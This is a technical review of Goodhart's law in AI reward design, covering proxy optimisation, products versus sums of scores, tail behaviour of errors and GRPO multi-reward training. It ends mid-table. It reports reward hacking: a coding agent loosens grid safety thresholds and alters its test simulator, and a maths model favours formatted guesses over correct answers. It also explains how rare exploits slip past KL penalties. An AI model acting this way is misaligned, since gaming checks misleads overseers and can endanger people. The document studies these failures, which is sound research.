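The proof extends the earlier argument. Because the set of states worth at least u is closed and bounded, some state in it has the highest proxy value. From that state, the system can lower an omitted feature and use the freed resources to raise a scored one. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state worth u or more, so it is worth less than u. A system that keeps raising the proxy eventually exceeds that highest value, and from then on its states are worth less than u.

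Diminishing returns make Compactness more likely to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as the gain in the target per extra unit of resources used on that feature. If sensitivity shrinks towards zero as a feature grows, then trading one feature for another may raise the target at first but eventually lowers it.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a content recommender with four features: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The target is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. When the system optimises ad revenue and engagement quality, the target rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens with every other pair. If no feature can go below 0, the best state has 5 points of each feature and a total of 20. Maximising the sum of only two features raises each to about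 7.07 and leaves the others at 0, for a total of 14.1. Maximising their product leads to the same state.

Neth argues that Compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when proxies fail. It is too weak because it can hold without any actual loss. In his example, the target is x + y, the cost limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below 0. Maximising x alone ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of about 4.25. That is a loss from a start at x = y = 3, where the total is 6, but a gain from a start at x = y = 2, where it is 4. Compactness holds in both cases, but there is no loss in the second because y has so little room to fall.

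Compactness is too strong because it excludes every target that has a lowest possible value. For example, passing x + y through an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1 preserves the ranking of states. Maximising x still leads to the same poor state, but Compactness no longer holds.

He proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state that is best for the target has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Full optimisation of the proxy puts all omitted features at their minimum, so it misses the best state. Actual Balance is stricter and concerns the starting point. It holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. Full optimisation then leaves the target lower than at the start.

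An example shows when these conditions hold. If the target is a product, every answer without candour is worth 0, so any answer with a positive value satisfies Actual Balance. If the target is a sum, neither condition holds, because the best answer has no candour. Omitting a feature is therefore especially harmful when the features are complements. Complements are also the main reason to multiply scores, so the designers with the best case for a product often have the most to lose from omitting a feature.

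### Starting near a trade-off

The theorems describe where optimisation ends, but people may stop it long before then. In *Constructing Goodhart*, Wentworth argues that whether a small amount of optimisation does harm depends on where it starts. He considers a factory whose managers maximise the number of nails it makes, although the nails' value also depends on their size and strength. If the factory begins with a randomly chosen mould, the nails are as likely to be too big as too small. If they are far too big to be useful, shrinking the mould lets the factory make more nails and brings them closer to a useful size.

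The trade-offs begin at the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no feature can improve unless another gets worse. Wentworth expects most real systems to start close to it, because people readily adopt changes that have no downside. Even on the frontier, the target may rise for a while. For example, a factory that makes too few nails because of needless perfectionism will benefit from making more until it reaches the best balance between quantity and quality.

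The candour example shows the same pattern. Suppose the assistant starts by putting 2 units of effort into each feature and leaves 4 units unused. It uses those 4 units first, then takes effort from candour.

| Stage | Accuracy | Clarity | Candour | Product of the two scores | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| No unused effort | 4 | 8 | 2 | 32 | 64 |
| One unit taken from candour | 4.5 | 9 | 1 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
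| All effort taken from candour | 5 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The score rises at every stage, but the target quadruples and then falls to zero. Starting with plenty of unused effort may delay the harm, but it doesn't change the final state. The delay isn't guaranteed because the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell doesn't require a system to use spare resources before it lowers an omitted feature.

Whether the third stage counts as a failure depends on what it is compared with. Neth distinguishes the loss relative to the best feasible state from the loss relative to the start. At 40.5, the answer is 24.5 points better than at the start but about 34 points short of the best. That shortfall is the relevant figure for deciding whether to measure the whole target, which is worthwhile only if the resources required are worth less than the shortfall.

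### When an omitted feature rises with the others

The model also assumes that the system can trade any feature for any other, but in real systems one action often changes several features. An assistant that checks its sources may correct errors and also discover which claims are uncertain, so rewarding accuracy could make it more candid about uncertainty. The more features the designer scores, the harder it may be to raise them all without also raising the unscored ones.

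Whether this happens depends on which actions raise the scored features most per unit of effort. Suppose each unit of effort spent checking sources adds 0.8 points to both accuracy and candour, while each unit of direct work on accuracy adds 1 point to accuracy. An assistant that maximises accuracy times clarity will then check no sources, and candour stays at 0. If checking adds 1.2 points to both instead, the assistant spends 5 units on checking and 5 on clarity. The answer then has accuracy 6, clarity 10 and candour 6, even though candour has no score.

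Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model a person who divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions, each of which may raise several features. An evaluator observes only the features and chooses a rule for scoring them. The model resembles economists' models of pay on measured tasks. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a general condition under which the evaluator can induce the effort she wants. She can do so exactly when the person can't improve the features by moving that effort to actions she does not want.

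One of their examples is a teacher who wants pupils to learn but can grade only a test and homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each grade, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test grade only, and an hour of looking up answers online adds 3 points to the homework grade only. If only the test counts, pupils do best by cheating. If both grades count equally, they do best by studying, which earns 4 points an hour instead of 3. Scoring homework as well as the test therefore encourages pupils to learn, even though learning itself has no score.

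This protection disappears if the shortcuts are efficient enough. If cheating adds 5 points an hour to one grade and looking up answers adds 5 points an hour to the other, half an hour of each raises both grades by 2.5 points, while an hour of studying raises both by 2. Then no rule that rewards higher grades can make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any such rule can induce the desired effort, some weighted sum can too. A product can still help when the best weighted sum leaves several choices tied, as in the original accuracy-and-clarity example.

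An omission is also harmless if everything the system controls affects the target only through the scored features. In Wentworth's factory, the number of machines affects the value of the output only through the number of nails, so the nail count is a good guide to how many machines to use. It is a poor guide to the shape of the mould, which also affects the nails' size.

More capable systems weaken this defence, because a wider search is more likely to find an action that raises only the scores. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so the code still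 passes. A less capable agent might have had to reduce outages by making the grid more reliable.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent is safe only if its objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They also prove that an objective with much less information can improve on uninformed behaviour if optimisation pressure is low enough. The first result assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. This is a strong assumption here because it rules out regularities such as careful answers usually being candid. A second version of this result lets similar outcomes share a value but still treats the values of separate groups as independent.

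The correlation between the score and the target among high-scoring options can mislead a designer about whether the omitted features are keeping up. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law (2025)* defines a benign case, in which the correlation disappears under optimisation but the target keeps rising, and a strong case, in which the target falls. A lost correlation is a good reason to examine the target directly, but it does not show that further optimisation will do harm.

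### Adding the missing scores

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that adding accurate scores for all the missing features can still lead to a bad result. They consider proxies that strictly increase in every feature that matters to the target, but may trade those features off at different rates than the target does.

Suppose the feasible feature values are bounded, and let η be some level of the target. Then some proxy of this kind brings the target to η or below under unlimited optimisation if and only if the target is η or less at some point on the Pareto frontier. The paper's example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can buy cheap ingredients for many meals or expensive ones for a few. Some scoring rule that rewards both features gives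 its highest score when the restaurant serves the most meals and satisfaction is at its minimum.

A shifted minimum rule shows why every frontier point is vulnerable. For any chosen point on the frontier, the rule subtracts that point's value on each feature from a state's score on the same feature, then takes the lowest result. The chosen point gets 0, and every other feasible state gets a negative number because it falls short of the chosen point on at least one feature. The proof requires a strictly increasing function, which a minimum is not, but Cross and colleagues construct one that is also highest at the chosen point.

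Once every feature has a score, the choice between a sum and a product matters again. In the candour example, a plain sum of all three scores is highest when clarity is 20 and the other features are 0, so the target is 0. A product with the wrong weights lowers the target less. If the designer raises accuracy to the eighth power before multiplying, the assistant puts 8 units into accuracy and 1 into each of the others. The target is then 8 × 2 × 1 = 16, which is far below 74 but above 0.

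If the target always rises with each feature, optimising such a proxy usually can't lead to the worst feasible state. Optimisation always ends on the frontier, and most frontier points are better on every feature than some other feasible state. Cross and colleagues find that the worst outcome is possible only when the feasible region has an unusual shape. The product target is an exception because it doesn't always rise with each feature. For example, extra clarity adds nothing to an answer without candour.

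They also study proxies that match the target on most states. At a railway junction with four possible switch settings, an AI system could value three settings exactly as people do and still prefer the fourth, which causes a crash. When states vary continuously, for any permitted rate of disagreement with the target, however small, some proxy leads to the worst outcome. These results show that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. They describe the proxy they construct for the continuous case as not particularly natural.

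### Changing the scores during optimisation

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies that do not require scoring every feature at once. The first holds the omitted features constant, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in the target. The second changes which features the proxy covers as the situation changes. In the combined method, the proxy covers only the most and least sensitive features at each step, and the system holds the rest constant. Under further assumptions about the shape of the target and the costs, this method leads to the best feasible state.

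The method works quickly in the candour example. Suppose the assistant spends 5 units on accuracy, 4 on clarity and 1 on candour, which gives a target of 40. A product target is most sensitive to the feature that has received the least effort, so the designer scores accuracy and candour and holds clarity constant. The assistant moves to 3 units on each of the scored features, and the target rises to 72. Next she scores clarity and accuracy. The assistant spends 3.5 units on each, which raises the target to 73.5, close to the maximum of 74.

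However, she needed a score for candour to do this. Neth objects that the method requires measuring every feature at some point, and its current contribution to the target, and that a proxy was supposed to make these measurements unnecessary. Holding an omitted feature constant is also difficult if nobody can observe it.

His more modest suggestion is to optimise the proxy until the target starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse overall. Even that can be hard to judge, because other events may affect the target and the effects of optimisation may take time to appear. For example, a lack of candour could easily go unnoticed because readers may not discover what an answer left out until after they have acted on it.

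## Models of when a product of scores behaves well

Suppose the designer has found a score for candour, so that every feature that matters to the target now has one. Multiplying the scores should then stop the assistant from neglecting any feature, whereas adding them would still let it put all its effort into clarity.

*Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-DoubtWeights* (Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge, 2019) lists three attractions of the geometric mean for building composite indices: it is less sensitive than an ordinary average to changes in a score's units, each further point on a score adds less than the last, and uneven scores lower the result. All three depend on what the scores mean and how reliably people can measure them.

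### Positive scores

Two negative scores multiply to a positive number. An incoherent answer full of falsehoods might score −4 for accuracy and −5 for clarity, which gives a product of 20, the same as for an answer that scores 4 and 5. Maximising the product could then push both scores further down. If only one score is negative, improving the other lowers the product. For example, at an accuracy of −4, raising clarity from 5 to 10 takes the product from −20 to −40.

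Learned reward models often produce negative scores, so a designer may want to convert them before multiplying. Replacing each score x with eˣ makes them all positive, but eˣ × eʸ = eˣ⁺ʸ, so the product ranks answers exactly as the sum does and no longer prevents neglect of one score. Setting negative scores to 0 still lets one bad score veto an answer, but it treats slightly and wildly inaccurate answers alike.

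Economists face the same problem when they combine the utilities of different people. The economist Moulin counts the product of utilities among three leading rules, alongside the sum and the egalitarian rule. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, consider utilities that have a meaningful zero but arbitrary units. They look for continuous rankings that stay the same when anyone's unit changes and that favour any change that makes everybody better off. When utilities can't be negative, the only such rankings are those given by products of powers, such as x₁² × x₂. Allowing negative utilities leaves only dictatorships, which the philosopher Nebel defines as rankings where one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when a particular person is at least as well off in it.

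Suppose a reader starts with accuracy 5 and clarity 10, and would be equally happy with twice the accuracy and a quarter of the clarity. Changing the units can turn these scores into any other positive pair. If her preferences don't depend on the units, she must therefore be indifferent to the same exchange from any positive starting scores, as accuracy² × clarity implies. With negative scores, however, an answer with accuracy −1 and clarity 0 has the same product, 0, as an answer with accuracy 0 and clarity 1, although the second is better on both features.

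A stricter requirement is that raising one score while the others stay the same always counts as an improvement. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* shows that no ranking of this kind meets this requirement when scores can be zero. A product fails it because making an answer with zero clarity more accurate leaves the product at zero. This is acceptable if the designer wants a zero on any score to veto the answer.

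### A zero that means worthless

Changing a score's unit can alter a sum's ranking of the options but not a product's, as in the first accuracy-and-clarity example. Moving a score's zero, by adding a constant a to x, raises every sum equally and so leaves the sum's ranking unchanged. It can alter the product's ranking, because the product becomes (x + a)y = xy + ay, and the extra term ay is larger for options with a higher y.

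Suppose judges rate accuracy and clarity from 1 to 5, where 1 means worthless. A perfectly clear answer with worthless accuracy gets 1 × 5 = 5, which beats the 4 of an answer rated 2 on both. Subtracting 1 from every rating changes the products to 0 and 1, so the second answer wins. A large offset makes a product behave almost exactly like a sum:

(100 + x)(100 + y) = 10,000 + 100(x + y) + xy

If x and y run from 0 to 5, the last term is at most 25, so it matters only when the sums are nearly equal.

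A designer can also set the zero too high. Some people rescale each score so that the worst option in a batch gets 0 and the best gets 1. If three answers had accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99%, the 90% answer would then get a product of 0, however good its other scores were.

### Features that need each other

A product can stop an easy score from absorbing all the effort. Suppose the combined score is x₁^a₁ × … × xₙ^aₙ and the assistant has B units of effort. Each unit spent on feature i adds rᵢ points to a score that starts at 0, so eᵢ units give xᵢ = rᵢeᵢ. The logarithm of the combined score is

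(a₁ log e₁ + … + aₙ log eₙ) + (a₁ log r₁ + … + aₙ log rₙ).

The second bracket is the same however the assistant divides its effort. In the first, extra effort on feature i raises the total at the rate aᵢ/eᵢ. These rates must be equal at the best split, since otherwise moving effort from a lower rate to a higher one would raise the score. Effort is therefore proportional to the exponents:

eᵢ = B × aᵢ / (a₁ + … + aₙ)

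The rates rᵢ don't affect the optimal split of effort. If a new tool made clarity a thousand times easier, so that each unit of effort added 2,000 points instead of 2, an assistant maximising accuracy times clarity would still spend half its effort on accuracy. An assistant maximising a weighted sum that counted accuracy three times as much as clarity would switch from spending all its effort on accuracy to spending it all on clarity.

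The equal split depends on scores that start at 0 and rise steadily with effort. If clarity starts at 30 without any effort, the assistant does best to spend all 10 units on accuracy, which seems sensible. Accelerating returns are more worrying. If clarity doubles with each unit of effort, the best split is 1.44 units on accuracy and 8.56 on clarity, because the logarithm of clarity rises by 0.69 per unit no matter how much the assistant has already spent on it. Honest work rarely has accelerating returns, but finding a way to exploit a score might.

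A product also spreads effort when this doesn't improve the target. Suppose an answer can explain an idea with a worked example or a diagram, and only the better of the two matters. If each unit of effort adds 1 point to either, a product leads the assistant to spend 5 units on each, for a target value of 5. Spending all 10 units on one would give 10. The loss is smaller if the target is accuracy plus clarity. In the original example, a product leads to 15 points and a sum leads to 20.

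### Low scores that people can trust

When scores are multiplied, a single false zero makes the product 0. If a good answer has ten scores, each with an independent 5% chance of falsely being 0, the chance that none of them is falsely 0 is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The product therefore rejects about 40% of good answers. With an average, a single false zero would lower a perfect answer's score by only a tenth.

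Drug designers have the same difficulty when they apply a series of pass-or-fail filters to candidate compounds. Drug Discovery News' *Multi-parameter optimization* considers ten filters that are each 90% accurate. If their errors are independent, an ideal compound passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. According to the article, requirements also often conflict, and very commonly no compound passes every filter. Keeping 95% of good options with ten scores would require a false-zero rate of about 0.5% on each.

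The harm from false zeros depends on how many good answers the search finds. Suppose each good answer independently has a 40% chance of being wrongly given a zero. A search that finds a hundred good answers will still have about sixty left, but if it finds only three, the product will reject all of them about 6% of the time. Systematic false zeros do more damage than random ones. For example, a judge who gives 0 to every unfamiliar argument will reject the most original answers however many the search finds.

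Replacing zeros with a small positive floor only partly corrects for false zeros. With a floor of 0.1, an otherwise perfect answer with one false zero has a product of 0.1, slightly below the 0.107 for an answer that scores 0.8 on all ten features.

### Errors without a common cause

A product offers less protection when one trick can raise several scores at once. For example, one language model trained on two rewards earned both by guessing.

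The size of the error in a product also depends on whether the scores' errors share a cause. Suppose each score equals its true value times an error factor, and the logarithm of each factor has standard deviation σ. The logarithm of the product's error factor then has standard deviation σ√n if the n errors are independent and nσ if they are identical. For ten scores with σ = 0.1, a typical error changes the product by a factor of about 1.37 if the errors are independent and 2.72 if they are identical. Shared errors damage an average too, but they also defeat the purpose of choosing a product so that one low score can veto a result.

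There is one compensation. If ten false zeros always occur together, the product rejects only 5% of good answers instead of 40%.

Averaging independent evaluations can also make very large errors rarer. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggests averaging enough of them to smooth out the extremes, but doubts that anyone can get real independence, since people who rate something separately still make related mistakes. Even with independence, averaging may not change how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. Suppose each of ten independent errors exceeds t with probability t⁻³. For large t, their average exceeds t mainly when a single error exceeds 10t. The probability of this is about 10 × (10t)⁻³, which is a hundredth of t⁻³ but still falls only as a power of t.

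### When very large errors take over

The distinction between heavy and light tails makes the earlier warning about large errors precise. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) with c > 0, as it does under a power law. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

Suppose the proxy is the target plus an independent error. If both the target and the error are light-tailed, a very high proxy value most likely comes from both being fairly high, because more extreme values of either one quickly become too improbable. For example, a normal variable that is at least 4 standard deviations above its mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above it. If the tails are heavy, a very high proxy value most likely comes from one enormous value, usually of whichever variable has the heavier tail.

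Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study selection that keeps only options whose proxy value exceeds a threshold. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, raising the threshold eventually brings the average target value back to what it was without selection. They also prove that if the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and the target has no upper limit, the average target value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

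Their results also weaken the case for the common safeguard of penalising a language model for its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. Suppose the original model's rewards exceed t with probability t⁻³. A modified model that gets rewards above 1,000 once in every thousand answers raises its average by at least about 1 point, at a divergence of only 0.013 nats. Getting rewards above a million once in a million answers brings a similar gain at a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. Such rare exploits incur almost no penalty, and they can raise the average reward even if the ordinary answers don't improve.

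Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, and found their scores looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also ran an adversarial search for text with unusually high rewards. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

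Light tails are not enough if the error depends on the target. In an example from the same paper, the target follows a standard normal distribution. Options with a target value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and the rest have no error. The errors average zero at every target value, yet very strong selection yields an average target value of 0. The highest scores come from mediocre options with large errors, because excellent options have no error to raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence explains why OpenAI found over-optimisation even though reward models seem to have light tails.

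El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the target changes as selection becomes stricter. With independent power-law errors and a target between 0 and 1, the average target value rises at first and then falls back to its starting level. Among the top options, the measure becomes negatively correlated with the target. This happens because an option with a lower target value needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error tends to exceed it.

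They estimate that trouble can begin when someone keeps a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the initial correlation between measure and target. That threshold is about the top 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These thresholds apply to thick-tailed errors. With normal errors, the correlation among the top options falls extremely slowly.

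If errors depend on the target, increasingly strict selection can make the average target value fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this happens even though the errors have the same mean and variance at every target value, because very large errors are more common when the target is worse. They also simulate a recommender system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 settings, the highest true score is 56,539, but the setting with the highest measured score has a true score of only 986. The simulation is deliberately simple, and they do not offer it as strong evidence about real recommenders.

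*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* covers two cases in which the target and error are dependent. In the first, they are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, and the average target value above a high threshold m is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). Since a + c is the covariance between the measure and the target, a measure that starts out positively correlated with the target stays useful under any amount of selection. In the second, errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be large when the target is low, and strict selection drives the target to its minimum. Unexpectedly, the target falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the tail alone is a poor guide when errors depend on the target.

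*Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes that harmful over-optimisation is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because the conditions for a good outcome are narrow and nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. The theorems support caution about strong optimisation, but they only show what follows from each pattern of error and do not establish how common each pattern is.

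### Bounded scores

Multiplying light-tailed scores can produce a heavy-tailed one. Suppose x and y are independent exponential variables with mean 1. The probability that x exceeds 20 is e⁻²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The product xy exceeds 20 whenever x and y both exceed √20, about 4.47, and this happens with probability e^(−8.94), or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. Uneven pairs such as 2 and 11 also give products above 20, and counting them raises the probability to about 5 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 250,000 times the probability for x alone. For any t > 0, the product exceeds t with probability at least e^(−2√t). This bound shrinks more slowly than e^(−ct) for any c > 0, so the product is heavy-tailed.

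Reinforcement learning usually raises the average score, so very large products can dominate training. An assistant whose answers always have a product of 10 averages 10. One that scores 20,000 once in a thousand answers and 0 otherwise averages 20, so training would favour it. If the product combines two scores, capping each at 10 would limit the product to 100 and the second assistant's average to 0.1. A best-of-n search doesn't have this problem because it uses only the ranking.

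Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, but only if the limit applies to each answer. If only the average is limited, a system can still easily reach that limit through rare, enormous rewards. Caps can also misrepresent the target. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading system with capped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

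Taking logarithms shows which errors matter for a product's ranking. If the target is the product of the true feature values, then

log measured product = log target + sum of the logarithms of the error factors.

This has the same form as a target plus an error, so the tail results for a single proxy apply to the logarithms, but only by analogy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* leaves the aggregation of several proxies to future work. The table covers the case where the errors are independent of the target and the logarithm of the target has an upper limit.

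| Overestimates of a score, as a ratio to its true value | Their logarithms | Result of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | Normal | Target approaches its maximum |
| Power law | Exponential | Target rises, then levels off |
| Heavier than any power law | Heavy-tailed | Target returns to its unselected average |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a formula for the middle row. If the logarithm of the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and overestimates exceed a ratio r with probability r⁻³, the average logarithm rises from 0.5 with no selection and levels off at 0.72 as selection gets stronger. A power-law error is therefore tolerable as a ratio, though it would be disastrous if it were added to the target. But the total error has roughly the same tail as the worst score's error, so nine well-behaved scores can't make up for one that occasionally overestimates by an enormous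 ratio.

Caps do not prevent such overestimates when true values are close to zero. If the highest possible score is 1, a feature with a true value of 0.5 can score at most twice its true value, while one with a true value of 0.001 can score a thousand times its true value. The worst options therefore have the most room for error, which resembles the dependence of error on true value that leads to unlimited harm in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's work. Even so, an exploit under a cap has to inflate the neglected feature's score, because high scores on other features cannot make up for a low one.

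### A search that can get above zero

If two options each score zero on at least one proxy, both products are 0, so comparing them doesn't show which option is better. Suppose an untrained assistant meets each of five requirements 10% of the time, independently, and scores 0 on any it fails. Only one answer in 100,000 will have a product above zero. A sum would still rank an answer that meets two requirements above one that meets none.

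A method that can measure slopes does slightly better. The product xyz changes with x at the rate yz, so if only x is zero, the slope still shows that raising x would help. If two or more scores are zero, the slope is zero in every direction.

Scores just above zero can also give a weak training signal. When x and y are both 0.01, their product changes with x at a rate of 0.01, while the logarithm of the product changes at a rate of 100. Training on the logarithm therefore gives a much stronger signal for raising low scores, but errors in those scores can then make training erratic.

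A designer could start with a sum and switch to a product once every score is positive, but she has to switch in time. In the example with accuracy, clarity and candour, maximising the sum leads to 20 points of clarity and zero for the other two, where the product of the three is flat. She can avoid this by starting from answers that already score above zero on every feature, if she can find some.

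### Diminishing returns and smooth minimums

Much of the case for a product rests on the assumption that people value balance. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that extreme results are bad only because of particular facts about human preferences, such as this one. He imagines a robot that can spend each turn in a left or a right square. It is 50.1% confident that people want it on the left and 49.9% confident that they want it on the right. Its best policy is to stay on the left forever. Moving between the squares would waste turns in the middle. Even someone who wanted the robot on the right would have endorsed this policy before learning the probabilities, though it seems to neglect their preference.

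Armstrong gets a different result with diminishing returns, where after n turns in a square, another turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1. The robot then visits both squares infinitely often, as long as it gives each a positive probability. He thinks diminishing returns are closer to how people value things, since twice as much friendship doesn't make up for a world with no fun.

"Infinitely often" can still mean very rarely. If the robot is 99% confident in the left square, its first turn on the right has an expected value of about 0.01. Another turn on the left is worth more than that until log n exceeds 98, which takes more than 10⁴² turns. A product has much stronger diminishing returns. If value grew with the logarithm of the time spent in each square, the effort-share rule would apply with the probabilities as exponents, and the robot would spend 1% of its time on the right.

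Armstrong also considers actions that serve both possible goals. If a third square were worth 0.7 to one goal and 0.5 to the other, the original robot's expected score there would be about 0.6 points per turn, and it would choose that square over either extreme. Goodhart's law therefore does less harm when such compromises exist. A rounded Pareto frontier has good compromises near the middle, so a small error in the weights causes only a small loss, whereas on a flat frontier the same error may push the system to an extreme.

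In a summary posted in the comments, a reader called Flo accepts most of these factors but doubts that anyone can predict how quickly returns diminish for each goal. Flo also expects limited resources to put the goals in conflict. Armstrong replies that most of the economy creates mutual gains despite limited resources, and that the real problem is directly opposed preferences. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objects to the assumption that the robot can't learn which goal is right. If it could, gathering information first would almost always be better than committing to the most likely goal or to the average.

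Armstrong's *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* compares a minimum rule with a weighted average over possible targets. In his model, some features are valuable and add up, while others are necessary, and the value disappears if any of these goes negative. A third group, such as suffering, carries a penalty that grows exponentially as it gets worse. If ten features might be necessary but only two are, letting one of the ten fail destroys the value in 20% of the possibilities. The average therefore falls by 20%, whereas a strict product or gate would fall to zero.

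He prefers the average because it takes account of how large each risk is. A minimum rule would give up any amount of other value to avoid a single negative feature, even if a trillion trillion features might matter and only a few do. If someone has a good argument for using a minimum, he thinks they should build its reasons into the average instead. But the average requires sorting features into the right categories, because a system that treats a necessary feature as merely valuable may sacrifice it to gain more of something else.

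One commenter defends using the minimum score in adversarial settings, giving the example of a driver crossing a field where an opponent has placed landmines. The driver can't treat the mines' positions as random, and it makes sense to plan for the worst arrangement because the opponent will look for it. A strong search for high scores acts much like that opponent.

*The reverse Goodhart problem*, also by Armstrong, points out that optimising a proxy need not eventually harm the target. For example, someone who cares about average welfare might maximise the welfare of the worst off, a proxy more cautious than the target. If the lowest level rises without limit, the average must rise too. Armstrong adds in the comments that Goodhart effects would be much weaker if people described their values using smooth minimums of the original features. A smooth minimum stays close to the lowest score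 but responds a little to the others. The geometric mean is a mild version. For scores of 2 and 8, the geometric mean is 4, while the average is 5 and the minimum is 2.

Several commenters think Armstrong's argument misses why people use proxies. In one construction, he takes a proxy U and a target V that optimising U eventually harms, then defines a new target, 2U − V, that optimising U eventually helps. The commenters reply that he has chosen the target to suit the proxy. People normally choose a proxy because it correlated with the target in the past, which is no reason to expect the correlation to hold under strong optimisation. One commenter accepts the worst-off proxy as a partial exception, since there is a mathematical reason for it to stay connected to the average.

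Another commenter expects average welfare to fall as a policy shifts entirely to the worst off. An example supports this. Suppose there are 10 units of resources, and raising welfare by one point takes 9 units for one person and 1 unit for another. Maximising the minimum gives each person 1 point, for a total of 2. Maximising the product splits the resources equally, for a total of about 5.6, and maximising the sum gives everything to the second person, for a total of 10. If the target is total welfare, the balance that makes a product attractive loses almost half of the achievable total, and maximising the minimum loses four fifths.

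## Training experiments that add an easy reward to a hard one

Most of the models so far describe which option has the highest combined score. A language model in training learns from answers it already produces rather than going straight to that option, so an easy reward can shape its behaviour before it learns to earn a harder one.

### How GRPO uses a combined reward

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular method of reinforcement learning for language models. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often eight. The training program works out each answer's combined reward and converts it into an advantage:

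advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. If one earns 1 and the other seven earn 0, the successful answer has an advantage of √7, about 2.65, and the others have about −0.38 each. These advantages would be the same if the successful answer had earned 0.1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards.

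GRPO computes the advantage from the combined reward alone, so when the format and correctness rewards are added with equal weight, it reinforces a wrong answer in the right format as strongly as a correct answer in the wrong format.

### A total that rose while accuracy fell

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 maths problems with three rewards of up to 1 point each. The accuracy reward was for a correct final answer, and the format reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer in separate labelled blocks. The length reward was 1 for answers of up to 2,800 tokens (words or parts of words) and fell to 0 at 3,000, where generation stopped. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the average accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 because the format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of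 a possible 2.

An answer of 2,800 tokens earned the same length reward as one of 50, so the reward did not directly favour very short answers. However, a long attempt at a hard problem could hit the 3,000-token limit before it was complete and lose all three rewards. A quick guess in the right format avoided this risk and earned at least 2 points. As these guesses became more common, the average answer length dropped sharply.

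The guesses also made it harder for the model to recover, because GRPO can't reinforce correct answers that the model doesn't produce. If every problem were equally hard, all eight answers in a group would be wrong 9% of the time at an accuracy of 0.258, and 47% of the time at 0.090.

To find the rewards that lag, fluctuate or stall, Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weighting keeps running estimates of each reward's average μᵢ, its standard deviation σᵢ and the latest change in its average, Δᵢ. If μ̄ is the mean of the three averages, the default settings give three signals (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

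Sᵢ = softplus(5(μ̄ − μᵢ))

Vᵢ = 1 + σᵢ/μᵢ

Pᵢ = softplus(−5Δᵢ)

Here softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive and rises with z. Sᵢ measures lag, Vᵢ fluctuation and Pᵢ stalling. Each reward's weight is proportional to SᵢVᵢPᵢ, and the three weights add up to 3.

For example, suppose each reward is either 0 or 1, accuracy averages 0.1, format and length each average 0.95, and all three averages are constant. Accuracy then gets a weight of about 2.87 and the others about 0.07 each. A wrong answer with the right format and length earns 0.13 points, while any correct answer earns at least 2.87.

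The table gives Qwen3-4B's average scores, out of 100, on three sets of maths problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
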